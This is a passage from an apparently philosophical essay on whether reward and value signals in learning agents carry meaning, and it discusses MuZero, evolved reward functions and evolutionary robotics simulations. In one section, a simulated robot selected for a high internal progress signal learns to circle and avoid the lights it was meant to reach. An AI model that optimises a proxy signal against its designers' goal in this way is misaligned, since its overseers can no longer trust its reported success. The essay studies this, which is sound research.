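3. Let the agent receive a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, with no discount for delay. The expected total reward is 1 × W(s) + 0 × (1 − W(s)) = W(s), so W is the value function of this reward.

V is therefore an ordinary value function on a different, unevenly spaced scale. The proof uses no facts about life, bodies or meaning, and it applies to survival as well as chess.

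Under MuZero's own rewards, the value of a position should equal the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. In a game without draws this is 2W − 1, where W is the chance of winning, so a 75 per cent chance of winning gets a value of 0.5, and the ideal valuation meets the tracking condition. If draws are possible, a position that MuZero is equally likely to win or lose has a value of 0, and so does a certain draw, although the chances of winning are 0.5 and 0. The valuation then fails the condition if success means winning, but meets it if a draw counts as half a success. The designers chose between these definitions when they scored a draw as 0, and nothing in the program's situation determines that choice.

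Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the probability of success directly, without any rewards. For an agent that must reach a goal without breaking certain constraints, such as dying of thirst, the probability is

chance of succeeding now + chance of being able to carry on × chance of success from the next situation

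If the agent has a 0.3 chance of succeeding now, a 0.6 chance of continuing and a 0.5 chance of succeeding if it continues, its overall chance of success is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. This calculation has the same recursive form as a value function, which supports the objection.

Ringstrom and Schrater conclude instead that reward should be abolished, because a single total doesn't show which events produced it. Their agents record where and when each success or failure is likely to happen. Two plans might each have a 0.8 chance of success but fail in different ways, one because the agent dies of thirst and the other because it runs into a different hazard. A valuation that tracks expected success gives both plans the same number, so Ringstrom and Schrater's objection to reward applies to it too.

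### Where the equivalence stops

The proof doesn't show that V is a utility function for survival. The robot's earlier valuation (99, 3, 3, 0) satisfies both suppositions, but it made the robot accept a coin toss that lowered its chance of survival. To rank every gamble correctly, f must be a straight line:

V(s) = a × W(s) + b, with a greater than 0

A valuation that tracks success and ranks outcomes in the same order is therefore weaker than a utility function for success. This corrects the objection but doesn't help the theory much. If the agent chooses only between outcomes that are certain, the shape of f doesn't affect its choices. If it also chooses between gambles, any nonlinearity in f can make it act against its own survival. Whatever V adds to expected success either has no effect on the agent's choices or does harm, at least by the standard that was supposed to give V its meaning.

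The objection has a weakness of its own, which is that being a value function is very easy. Take any valuation whatever, and let the reward in each situation be

reward = V(now) − γ × expected V(next)

For a given way of acting, V is then the value function of that reward. Suppose the robot always goes from near the dock to the dock, and γ is 0.9. For (99, 3, 3, 0) to be its value function, the reward for being near the dock would have to be −86.1, because 3 − 0.9 × 99 = −86.1. No designer would choose such a reward, but it exists. So a critic who says only that a valuation is the value function of some reward has said nothing about that valuation. The objection is strong because the reward in the proof is simple and engineers routinely use rewards like it.

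### What the formula leaves out

Defenders can accept the proof and deny that it counts against meaning. Dismissing a valuation as "only" a value function assumes that value functions mean nothing, and some accounts of content imply that they do mean something. On Butlin's account, the Atari program DQN has goals, and by Demski's test its value estimates are about future reward. MuZero's training also fits its value estimates to later results, so by the same test they would be about its future score. If that is right, a valuation that tracks survival may have content too, but survival would lose its special status, because the valuation would have content for the same reason as any other well-trained value function.

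Another answer is that states with different effects and origins can implement the same function. An insurance company could keep a table of the robot's chances of survival in each situation, and the robot's controller could contain an identical table. Changing a number in the company's table would change the premium, while changing the same number in the controller would change where the robot goes. An actuary might have calculated the company's table, while the robot learned its own by trial and error. A mathematical function doesn't include these effects or origins, so proving that two functions are equal can't show that the states have the same meaning.

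MuZero's value estimates can stay the same while their influence on its moves changes. With a full search, they help decide which moves it explores and plays. Schrittwieser and colleagues also ran it on Atari games with a single simulation per move, so that it selected moves from the policy alone, and it still played well. In that mode the network gives every position the same value as before, but the values no longer influence the moves. The estimates then lose their meaning if meaning depends on what a state does now, but they can keep it if meaning depends on training history, because training shaped them to fit the results.

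This answer succeeds against the relabelling objection, but only by giving up the claim that tracking success gives a valuation its meaning. If meaning comes from origin or causal role instead, the tracking condition at best describes valuations that happen to be accurate. The disagreement then becomes the one between teleosemanticists and their critics over whether a valuation's history matters to its meaning.

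### Equal values, different actions

A valuation that keeps only differences in success also discards information that the agent needs. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, illustrate this with an agent on a line of whole numbers. The agent can move one step left or right, and its goal is one step away. The value of its situation depends only on the distance to the goal, so it is the same whichever side the goal is on. If the agent knows only the distance, it can calculate the value perfectly but cannot tell which way to go.

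Hyeon and colleagues study robots with two levels of control. A planner chooses a subgoal, and a controller receives a compressed code for the subgoal and carries it out. The code is *value-sufficient* if it preserves everything about the goal that is needed to calculate the value, and *action-sufficient* if it preserves everything needed to choose the best action. For value-sufficient codes, they prove that

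missing information = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V)

Here, I is mutual information, A is the best action, G the goal, S the situation, V the value and Z the code. The first term is the information the goal provides about the best action once the value is known, and the second is how much of that information the code preserves. If the goal on the line is equally likely to be on either side, the first term is 1 bit. A code that contains only the distance preserves none of it, so the whole bit is missing.

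To check that this matters in practice, they built a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent picks up one of two cubes and takes it to a target. The grid is small enough to calculate every best action exactly. Codes that lost little information about actions tended to succeed, even if they lost information about value. For instance, a code that recorded only the target's direction did well without its distance, but one that recorded only the exact value did badly.

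They then trained controllers for harder simulated tasks, using codes learned either from values or from actions. The figures are success rates for the same type of two-level system.

| Task | Code learned from values | Code learned from actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% |
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% |
| Cubes, seen through pixels | 5% | 53% |

When the controller received the complete, uncompressed subgoal, it succeeded in only 23 per cent of attempts with three cubes, because irrelevant detail makes subgoals harder for the planner to predict. A simpler method without the two-level design did better than that design with two cubes, reaching 69 per cent. But the comparison between codes is convincing, and its result was the same in every setting tested.

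An agent can store directions outside its valuation. But if its states had meaning only through the valuation, "left" and "right" would mean the same to the agent on the line, even though its success depends on telling them apart. So on a theory of this kind, other states, such as MuZero's policy, must have content too.

Jinke He (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating ways of playing that it hasn't encountered. MuZero's policy partly makes up for this by steering the search towards moves for which the model is more accurate. What MuZero learns about a game therefore depends on how it plays as well as on what affects the score.

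### Does fitness beat truth?

Some researchers think natural selection has made animals resemble MuZero more than we suppose. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that perception is like a computer desktop, whose icons are useful because they hide the machine's inner workings. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, supports this view with a theorem about two strategies.

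Both strategies receive an ambiguous signal from each available option. The Truth strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each signal and chooses the signal whose most probable state has the higher fitness. The Fitness-only strategy calculates the average fitness behind each signal, weighted by probability, and chooses the signal with the highest average. In the paper's example, an organism must choose between two signals that could come from three foods.

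| Food | How common it is | Chance of producing signal 1 | Chance of producing signal 2 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| Second | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Third | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Signal 1 most probably comes from the second food, worth 4, and signal 2 from the third, worth 3, so Truth chooses signal 1. But signal 2 has a one-in-five chance of coming from the first food, which is worth 20. The average fitness is 5 for signal 1 and 6.6 for signal 2, so Fitness-only chooses signal 2 and does better.

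Fitness-only can never earn less on average from its favourite signal, because it picks the highest average by definition. With n possible signals, Prakash and colleagues put the probability that it strictly dominates Truth at no less than

(n − 3) / (n − 1)

This is 0.8 for 11 signals and 0.98 for 101. They calculate it by counting the combinations of choices in which the two strategies agree, assuming that fitness has no particular relation to how common each state is. It is weak evidence of how often the strategies would disagree in an actual habitat.

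The theorem also proves less than its name suggests. Fitness-only requires accurate probabilities for the three foods and the value of each. Truth starts with the same information but discards most of it by treating its best guess as certain. An organism that kept all the probabilities and used them to choose would also earn 6.6. So the example shows that ignoring uncertainty is a mistake, which decision theorists already knew, and it gives no reason to think that accurate information about the world is useless.

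A contribution to the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) made a related criticism of Hoffman's earlier simulations. In a game where payoffs don't always match resources, the winning strategy accurately represents payoffs, while the losing one accurately represents resources. On this reading, one kind of accurate representation beat another. This helps defenders of valuations, because a state that tracks payoffs would be about something real. But it also limits the content of valuations, since the state would be about payoffs alone.

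### An agent with many goals

The argument for ignoring everything except fitness looks weaker if the agent has several goals. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. The frog can treat very fresh and very salty pools as the same when it lays eggs, because both are useless for that purpose. But if the best larvae to eat live in fresh water, a frog that can't tell the two kinds of pool apart will go hungry.

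Berke and colleagues tested the idea by simulating evolution. Each agent saw 11 quantities of a resource in two colours, and its genes determined which quantities looked red and which looked green. These colour assignments stayed the same when the agent's task changed. The agent always had access to each quantity's value for its current task, and it chose the colour with the higher average value. A population of 1,000 agents performed 100 rounds per generation for 1,500 generations, and better agents left more offspring. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times for each number of tasks.

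An agent's vision counted as accurate if every quantity it saw as red was larger than every quantity it saw as green, or the reverse. Accurate vision became the most common type in 8 per cent of the simulations with one task, 12 per cent with five, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. With 2,000 tasks, 82 per cent of the agents divided the quantities as evenly as possible, five in one colour and six in the other.

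Prakash and colleagues had already argued that changing goals make no difference, because their theorem holds at each moment for whatever fitness function applies then. This is correct if perception can change along with the goal. The agents in the simulations had to use the same colours for every task, so the best colours for one task were often bad for the next. Berke and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on this constraint. Whether human perception is similarly fixed is controversial, although people still see visual illusions after learning that they are illusions.

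"Accurate" is also a modest standard here, since two colours can show only whether a quantity is large or small. The payoffs also followed smooth curves, so neighbouring quantities tended to be worth similar amounts. If payoffs had varied randomly from one quantity to the next, preserving the order of the quantities would have had no advantage. Angelucci's *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* reaches a similar conclusion by considering a changing environment, in which apparently useless information increases fitness up to a point.

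The simulations closely match what Grimm and colleagues proved about models. A robot with one task could be wrong about rooms A and B, and a second task exposed the mistake. In both cases, adding standards of success forces the agent to keep distinctions that no single standard requires.

This helps to determine what a state is about, but it counts against the tracking condition. A colour that serves 2,000 tasks doesn't track success at any of them, because red may be good for one task and bad for the next. Its usefulness across all of them is easiest to explain by a constant relation between colour and quantity, with red for larger quantities, for example, and green for smaller ones. The colour's content would then be the quantity, and the agent would need separate valuations to determine how good or bad that quantity is for the task at hand.

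## Learning agents whose rewards were chosen for fitness

The rewards that produce the fittest agents generally don't mirror fitness. Computer scientists found this by fixing what counts as fitness, trying out many reward functions, and checking which one produced the fittest agents. MuZero's designers chose its reward in what seems the obvious way. They wanted it to win games, so they rewarded it for winning. If this were also the best way to choose a reward, natural selection should have produced animals that find rewarding exactly what raises their fitness.

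### The best reward for a particular learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the idea a precise form. They start with a learning agent, a set of reward functions it could have, a range of environments, and a fitness function F. To test a reward function r, they put the agent in an environment drawn from the range and let it learn from r for a lifetime. F then assigns a number to the whole history h of that lifetime. The *optimal reward function* is

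r* = the r that gives the highest expected F(h)

The agent receives r at every step, never F, and learns a value function from r. Psychologists similarly distinguish primary rewards, such as food, which are rewarding from birth, from secondary rewards, such as the sound of a tin opener, which an animal learns to like because food follows. Singh and colleagues expected the optimal primary reward to reflect what all the environments have in common, and the learned values to reflect the details of one environment, such as where the food is.

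### Hunger and thirst

Their first test used a 6 × 6 grid with internal walls. One corner had food and another had water, and the corners changed from one lifetime to the next. Eating relieved hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added one to fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step.

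The reward depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of assigning rewards between −1 and 1 to the four combinations, running agents for lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

| Agent's condition | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
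| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

This reward gives a hungry agent an extra penalty of 0.04 if it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based reward had some such penalty. Fitness peaked at 0.04 and dropped quickly on either side. Some other rewards made avoiding thirst so rewarding that agents were thirsty far less of the time but didn't eat enough.

Avoiding thirst is relevant to the agent's fitness. A drink lasts ten steps on average, and the nearest other corner is at least five moves away, so the agent has at most a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of reaching the food before it is thirsty again. Thirst therefore lowers the number of meals it can expect, and a perfect value function based on fitness alone would reflect this. With unlimited experience, the agent would eventually learn such a function. The penalty builds in this knowledge from birth, so the agent does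 not have to learn it again in every new environment.

Comparing two kinds of fitness-based reward also suggests that the agent's limits as a learner are responsible. The simple kind gives a positive number for being fed and zero for everything else. The other kind can use any two numbers, such as 1 for being fed and −0.05 for everything else. A perfect planner would behave the same way under both, as long as being fed earned the higher number, because adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. But the agent did very poorly with the best simple reward and better with the best two-number reward. Singh and colleagues think this is because negative rewards encourage exploration. The agent starts with estimates close to zero for every action, so an action that has brought a small penalty looks worse than one it hasn't tried.

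### What happens to the tracking condition

With success measured in meals, the fitness-based reward fails the tracking condition because it gives a hungry agent the same number whether or not it is thirsty. The best reward separates those two cases but ignores location, so it gives the same number beside the food as on the far side of the grid. It also gives a fed agent 1.0 if it is thirsty and 0.5 if it isn't, which is the wrong order because the thirsty agent has worse prospects. This probably does little harm, because the agent can't influence whether thirst returns just after a meal. On average a meal earns it 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

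A perfect value function for meals would meet the condition. So the condition may be a reasonable requirement for what an agent has learned, but it is a bad rule for choosing the reward that an agent with limited experience learns from.

This only partly answers the relabelling objection. The best reward is not just relabelled fitness, because it distinguishes an agent that is both hungry and thirsty from one that is only hungry, and no rescaling of the fitness gained at each step could do that. But it is still an ordinary reward function, chosen only for its effect on fitness, and using it in reinforcement learning required no new kind of valuation.

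### Opening empty boxes

A second test put a box in each of two corners. When the agent opened a closed box that contained food, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat during that step or the food escaped. Open boxes closed again with probability 0.1 per step. In one version, lifetimes lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the other, lifetimes lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

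Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions that depended on hunger and the state of the boxes. In the version with delayed food, the best function gave a hungry agent a reward of −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore learned to open boxes during the 10,000 steps before any food arrived. When food arrived, it began eating at close to its full rate, running back and forth between the two boxes. Agents with the best fitness-based reward only then started learning that boxes were worth opening.

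This reward is less directly tied to fitness than the thirst penalty. A half-open box at step 3,000 is empty and will close long before any food appears, so it helps only an agent that still has to learn how to get food. To track that benefit, a valuation would have to account for what the agent doesn't yet know. The reward also depends on information the agent couldn't have had, because the search selected it using results from the second half of many lifetimes.

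Animals seem to have rewards like this too. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. A learned association between exploring and food is a poor explanation for this, because a learned reward loses its effect unless the original reward keeps following it, and exploring stays rewarding without food. The paper concludes that no sharp computational line separates curiosity from hunger. Both are primary rewards, and they differ in how directly the behaviour they encourage contributes to reproduction.

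### Inherited evaluations

Earlier researchers had let simulated evolution choose the evaluations. In Ackley and Littman's *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), natural selection was the only feedback. Each organism inherited two neural networks. One evaluated the organism's situation and never changed during its life, while the other chose its actions and learned from those evaluations. According to the lecture notes *GAs in Scientific Models*, an organism that had stored enough energy cloned itself or mated with a neighbour. Learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that lasted to the end of the simulation.

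Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, pointed out that evaluation was rather easy for these organisms because their evaluation networks received signals for health and energy, which determined who died and who reproduced. To test whether accurate evaluations could evolve without such signals, they built three small worlds, each with 16 numbered states and four actions. Entering a state changed an agent's fitness by −1, 0 or +1, but the agent received only the state's number, in binary.

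The evaluations that evolved were never fully accurate. In the most favourable world, agents with one type of architecture reached an average correlation of just over 0.7 between evaluation and fitness after 200 generations. Some of the errors turned out to be useful. One agent from the last generation could reach three states from state 12:

| State it could enter | Effect on fitness | Agent's evaluation |
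|---|---|---|
| 13 (by two of its four actions) | −1 | 0.005 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.745 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.000 |

This agent's learning rule treated any evaluation above 0.5 as a success and anything else as a failure. Since no action in state 12 raises fitness, an agent that counted only gains as successes would have learned nothing there about which action to prefer. This agent overrated state 14, so it trained itself to go there. Before learning, it had usually gone to state 13 and lost fitness.

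The accuracy of the evaluations could also depend on how much the agents needed them. Agents also inherited the starting weights of their action networks, so a population could evolve good behaviour that required no learning. In one long run, agents from generation 400 performed better before any learning than agents from generation 20 did after 100 rounds of learning. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin had predicted in 1896 that evolution could make learned behaviour innate in this way.

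When agents relied mostly on innate behaviour, there was little selection pressure for their evaluations to be accurate. In two of the three worlds, agents of the same type as in that long run had evaluations that barely correlated with fitness when they had 100 rounds to learn. Batali and Grundy then gave every newborn random starting behaviour, so that it could improve only by learning. The agents did much worse, but their evaluations tracked fitness more closely. The change made little difference to the evaluations of another type of agent, so the effect isn't universal. Still, the results show that a population can do well with evaluations that have almost no connection to fitness, so we can't infer that these agents' evaluations were accurate just because the agents were well adapted.

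### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

In all these experiments except Ackley and Littman's, researchers wrote down a fitness score and used it to choose the winners. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, did without one. Their agents roam a walled area and gain energy by eating. They lose a little at every step and more if they move forcefully. The chance of dying rises with age and with falling energy, and the chance of having a child rises with energy. Each agent learns from this reward:

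reward = w₁ × food eaten + 0.01 × w₂ × force of movement

A child inherits its parent's weights, w₁ and w₂, with small random changes. It also gets 40 per cent of the parent's energy, but the network that controls its movements starts untrained. The child therefore inherits what to pursue but has to learn how to pursue it, much like Batali and Grundy's newborns, which behave randomly at first.

Kanagawa and Doya started five populations with weights close to zero and let them evolve for 300 to 400 generations. By the end, the weight for food was almost always positive and usually above 4. The weight for movement varied more. Three populations evolved a small penalty, as one would expect since movement uses energy, but the other two evolved a large reward. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a large reward for moving gives newborns something to learn from before they find any food, although it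 makes experienced foragers waste energy.

Survival also had to be difficult enough. Agents in a smaller area with the same food supply lived for 120,668 steps on average, compared with 6,310 in the original area, but their food weight rarely became large and their movement weight showed no clear trend. When the food moved from corner to corner instead, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five populations. In an easy environment, agents can evidently live long with rewards that are only loosely related to what keeps them alive.

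The most surprising results came from adding other kinds of food. One kind supplied only a fifth of the normal energy, and its weight ended up anywhere from clearly negative to positive. A negative weight may help agents by keeping them from wasting time on poor food when better food is available. Another kind was poisonous and took 0.4 or 0.6 units of energy from an agent (the paper gives both figures), while normal food added 1. In most populations the weight for poison was still positive, though smaller than the weight for normal food.

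Kanagawa and Doya compare the unstable weights to the variety of individual preferences, but weak selection may be enough to explain them. The area could hold up to 120 normal items and up to 40 poisonous ones. An agent that ate them in that proportion would still gain 2.4 to 2.6 units from every four items, so a taste for poison would be harmful but seldom fatal. The experiment gives no reason to think that this taste helped the agents.

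These agents show that a learner can be mistaken in two ways: it can predict its rewards wrongly, or the rewards themselves can be a poor guide to survival. If an agent expects poison to be rewarding, eats some and gets the reward, it has made only the second mistake. The agent can't discover this by learning from its rewards, because further learning only makes it better at finding poison. The reward is wrong when judged by the pattern of births and deaths, which the agent doesn't represent. Theories that derive content from selection would have trouble with this case, since a weight that selection never favoured has no function that it could fail to perform.

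### Does selection make a reward the agent's own?

The fact that a reward comes from inside an agent doesn't settle whether the agent owns it. Singh and colleagues correctly observe that an animal's reward signals always originate inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system, even when the food is outside. But if a company moved the program that scores a warehouse robot from a server into the robot's computer, the robot's goals would stay the same.

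Its origin in selection looks more promising, since nobody chose the food weights in Kanagawa and Doya's populations. However, not every search through possible rewards seems to make a reward the agent's own. A computer found the best reward in the hungry-thirsty world by testing 3,240 candidates and keeping the one that led to the most meals, much as engineers tune a product. Because the researchers had also chosen meals as the measure of success, van Hateren would presumably regard these agents' goals as parasitic on human goals, as he does the goals of robots bred for speed.

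Kanagawa and Doya's agents have a better claim to meaning and goals, because their own births and deaths determined which rewards spread. But programmers wrote the rules for birth and death, and chose how much energy the agents used so that the populations would keep going. When they doubled the energy an agent used at rest, nine out of ten populations died out.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, treat where rewards come from and what makes something an agent as separate questions. They were responding to the computer scientists David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan, who had complained that their field describes environments carefully but has no standard definition of an agent. Hamidi and Deacon accept that evolution can explain where an animal's rewards come from. They add that selection may also happen inside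 a brain, if patterns of neural activity copy themselves with variations and compete. An individual could then acquire new reward functions during its life, and selection would no longer happen entirely outside the organism. They acknowledge that this mechanism is hypothetical.

Hamidi and Deacon deny, however, that evolution explains agency. They argue that evolution has no goals and can begin only where things already maintain and copy themselves, so it can't explain how such things are possible. Even DNA carries information only for a system that can read it. Like the enactivists, they therefore start from metabolism, and they want a thermodynamic theory of how organisms sustain themselves. They consider such a theory necessary for explaining agency, but not sufficient for explaining human agency.

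The part of the argument about evolution is convincing, and the simulations support it. Kanagawa and Doya's agents evolve even though they don't maintain themselves and a computer program copies them, so selection can evidently operate on things that no enactivist would call agents. The positive part of the argument is weaker. Hamidi and Deacon give good reasons to think that organisms needed a metabolism before they could evolve, but it doesn't follow that anything with goals must have one.

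A programmer could also type the four numbers of the best hungry-thirsty reward into a new agent without running any search. The new agent would learn and behave just like the original. If selection made the reward the original's own, the two agents would differ only in their history, as the frog and its duplicate do. If ownership requires a metabolism, neither agent owns its reward.

In a weaker sense, a goal is an agent's own if the agent pursues it even when doing so doesn't serve the purpose of whoever or whatever selected the reward. The agent in the boxes world meets this standard. If the food never came, it would keep opening boxes and earning reward, even though it would fail completely by the experimenters' measure. But any robot whose designer chose its reward badly also meets this standard, so this kind of ownership requires neither selection nor survival.

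## The robot that reports how well it is doing

Rohde and Di Paolo (2006), in *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, evolved a simulated robot that drives towards a series of lights. One of its neurons becomes more active as the robot gets closer, so the neuron's activity could be read as the robot's judgement of its own progress. When they let the neuron's output determine how the robot's behaviour changed, the robot was avoiding the lights within 50 generations. This result counts against the view that a state is about success because it tracks success.

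### Value systems

Rohde and Di Paolo were criticising the idea of a *value system*, a separate part of a brain or robot that detects whether things are going well and uses this to steer learning. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman made value systems part of his theory of neuronal group selection, in which learning works somewhat like natural selection. A developing brain forms many slightly different circuits. When a movement turns out well, a value signal strengthens the connections that helped produce it, so similar movements become more common. Evolution has built a standard for what counts as going well into the value system, so the rest of the brain doesn't need one.

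Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, describes two such machines that his group built. Darwin III is a simulated creature with a movable eye and a four-jointed arm. One of its built-in values is "seeing is better than not seeing": whenever something strongly stimulates the centre of its retina, the connections that were active just beforehand get stronger. The eye learned to follow moving objects, though nobody had programmed its movements. Darwin IV controlled a real wheeled robot about a metre high, which learned to sort blocks using value signals from its snout. Without value circuits, Darwin III never settled into a pattern of behaviour and Darwin IV didn't sort the blocks.

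Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier recommended value systems to roboticists in their textbook *Understanding Intelligence* (1999). They argued that an autonomous robot needs some way to judge what is good for it, and that a value system provides one. They also saw a trade-off, because a very specific value system makes the robot inflexible while a very general one hardly constrains what it learns.

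Value systems look a lot like reward moved inside the agent, and Rohde and Di Paolo describe a value system's output as an internally generated reinforcement signal. *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning* (Merrick, 2010) accordingly proposes a neural network that combines various value systems with reinforcement learning.

In 1997 the developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska asked whether a value system was a "vestigial ghost in the machine". Many roboticists had given up on a central intelligence that interprets the world and tells the body what to do. A value system seemed to bring back a small piece of it, a part that classed things as good or bad and directed the rest of the system. Rutkowska accepted that such circuits might work in particular cases, but she thought them fragile and limited by criteria that a designer or evolution had fixed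 in advance. She argued that more flexible behaviour would require a more general-purpose kind of value.

### Two light sensors and a meter

Rohde and Di Paolo's robot is round, with two wheels and two light sensors. Each sensor registers only whether a light is within range, not how bright it is. One sensor points 60 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the other 60 degrees to the right, and each covers half a circle. Both therefore detect a light within 30 degrees of straight ahead, and neither detects one directly behind. A single reading gives very little information about how far away the light is.

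A genetic algorithm evolved the robot's neural network in populations of 30. In each trial, four to six lights appeared one after another, at distances of 10 to 30 times the robot's width. Fitness combined two scores. The light-seeking score was the share of the starting distance the robot had closed, averaged over the trial, minus a deduction for turning. For example, a robot that started 100 units from a light and is now 25 units away scores 0.75 at that moment, before the deduction.

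The other score measured how well the output of one neuron, the estimator, matched this progress:

signal score = √(A × B)

A is the share of the error that the signal removes compared with always guessing the average, and B is the same for changes in the signal, compared with always guessing no change. A signal with A = 0.8 and B = 0.5 would score √0.4, or about 0.63. A signal that did no better than guessing on either measure would score zero. The two scores then gave

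fitness = light seeking × signal score + 0.001 × light seeking

The small second term allowed light seeking to evolve before any robot had a useful signal.

Rohde and Di Paolo analysed one robot in detail. They chose it because it was simple and estimated its progress in the way that evolved most often. Its sensors connect directly to its motors and to the estimator, with no neurons in between, and it has hardly any memory. The estimator's output has no effect on the robot.

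| Sensors that detect light | Signal | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | about 0 | slowly forward, turning slightly right |
| Right only | about 0 | sharper right turn |
| Both | about 0.5 | nearly straight, drifting right |
| Left only | about 0.8 | left turn |

Over a whole trial, the signal followed the robot's progress very closely, even though "light on the left is good, light on the right is bad" seems an absurd way to judge distance. The signal works because of how the robot moves. When a new light appears, the robot turns right until its left sensor detects it. It then drives almost straight, drifting right until the light leaves the right sensor's range, and turns left to bring the light back into range. These straight stretches get shorter as the robot approaches. Once it arrives, it circles the light anticlockwise, with only the left sensor lit.

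The signal therefore rises on average, although it has only three levels. Suppose that early in the approach both sensors are lit 80 per cent of the time, and only the left sensor is lit the rest of the time. The average signal is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the proportions later reverse, the average is 0.74, and at the light it is 0.8.

Once, a new light happened to appear on the robot's left. The robot immediately started to approach it, and the signal was high although the light was still far away. Rohde and Di Paolo call this "justified optimism", since the robot would soon arrive, and consider the signal a better measure of performance than their own. Their assessment is generous, because the estimator depends only on the sensors and the signal would have been just as high if the wheels had jammed.

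### Selecting for a high signal

In the next experiment, Rohde and Di Paolo kept the estimator fixed and evolved only the strengths of the three connections from sensors to motors. They now scored the robots by how high their signal was, no longer by whether they reached lights. They meant this to imitate a value system guiding learning, with changes across generations of robots standing in for changes within one brain.

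Light seeking deteriorated quickly, even though the connections changed very little. By generation 50 the robot avoided the light by driving in a large circle. This makes sense because the estimator gives a constant 0.8 to a robot that always keeps the light on its left, at any distance. The original robot got about 0 while it searched for each light and 0.5 for much of the approach.

Rohde and Di Paolo call this process *semantic drift*. The signal changes the behaviour, which changes what the signal correlates with, so the next change the signal favours has even less to do with reaching lights. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, apply the term to any local process that is no longer about what it was about when it was selected. Their example is a patient who takes increasing doses of a drug until the body depends on it. A dose that would kill most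 people now keeps the patient alive. The drug has become good for the patient through changes in the whole body, without a dedicated value circuit.

It is debatable whether the robot's signal changed its meaning. The estimator responded to the sensors in the same way throughout, and only the signal's correlation with progress disappeared. Evolution had selected the estimator for matching progress, so some teleosemanticists could say that the signal still means progress and that the circling robot is badly mistaken. Millikan would find this harder to say, because nothing in the robot used the signal while the estimator was evolving. Calling the change semantic drift assumes that meaning depends on the current relation between the signal, the robot's behaviour and its surroundings.

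A further comparison suggests that the signal was sensitive to changes in behaviour. Robots evolved both to seek lights and to estimate their progress were worse at finding lights than robots evolved only to seek them, so Rohde and Di Paolo suspected a trade-off. They took successful light seekers and evolved an estimator for them, either fixing the light-seeking behaviour or letting it continue to evolve. Robots with fixed behaviour did better on average at both tasks. Rohde and Di Paolo had expected the opposite, because robots whose behaviour was still evolving could adopt movements that made progress easier to estimate. In those robots, good solutions repeatedly appeared and were then lost.

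### Correlation without judgement

Neuroscientists have found groups of cells in the brainstem and limbic system that respond to important events and modify connections in the cortex. Edelman took this as evidence for value systems. Rohde and Di Paolo accept that these cells exist and probably matter for learning, but deny that a correlation between the cells' activity and important events shows that the cells are judging anything. The argument is convincing, because their robot's estimator correlated well with success when the robot behaved in one particular way, even though the estimator's output had no effect.

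Rohde and Di Paolo also evolved robots in which the estimator could influence other neurons, and light seeking in some of them depended crucially on it. It passed on an inverted copy of the right sensor's reading, which helped the robot turn left when the light left that sensor's range. Removing the estimator would have ruined the robot's performance, even though it only relayed a sensor reading. Removing a circuit and seeing what the machine can no longer do, as Edelman did, is therefore not enough by itself to show that the circuit evaluates anything. The evidence is more persuasive in his machines because he knew from the design that the circuits strengthened connections after good outcomes.

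The estimator also raises a problem for the tracking condition. Its output at any single moment fails the condition, because it is 0.8 both when the robot is at the light and when the light is far away on the left. But its average output over time nearly meets the condition, and most theorists don't require a perfect match. If a close match were enough for content, the signal would mean that the robot was doing well. It would lose that meaning as soon as someone adjusted the connections to the wheels, even if the estimator and its inputs stayed the same.

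Rohde and Di Paolo conclude more boldly that an "embodied value system" is a contradiction in terms. If a value circuit depends on the agent's behaviour, learning will make it drift. If it doesn't, its meaning has to be fixed in advance, so it will work only in situations that its designers or evolution prepared it for. They acknowledge that fixed value systems have worked in robots with a narrow range of behaviour, but object that living bodies constantly change and that a fixed system could never produce new values.

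The second objection is weaker than it looks. Rolf and Crook's *What if* discusses robots that create novel goals, drawing on the idea that a value system could produce them. A robot with a fixed preference for unfamiliar objects could acquire goals that nobody foresaw, even though the underlying value would not be new.

### Would better testing prevent drift?

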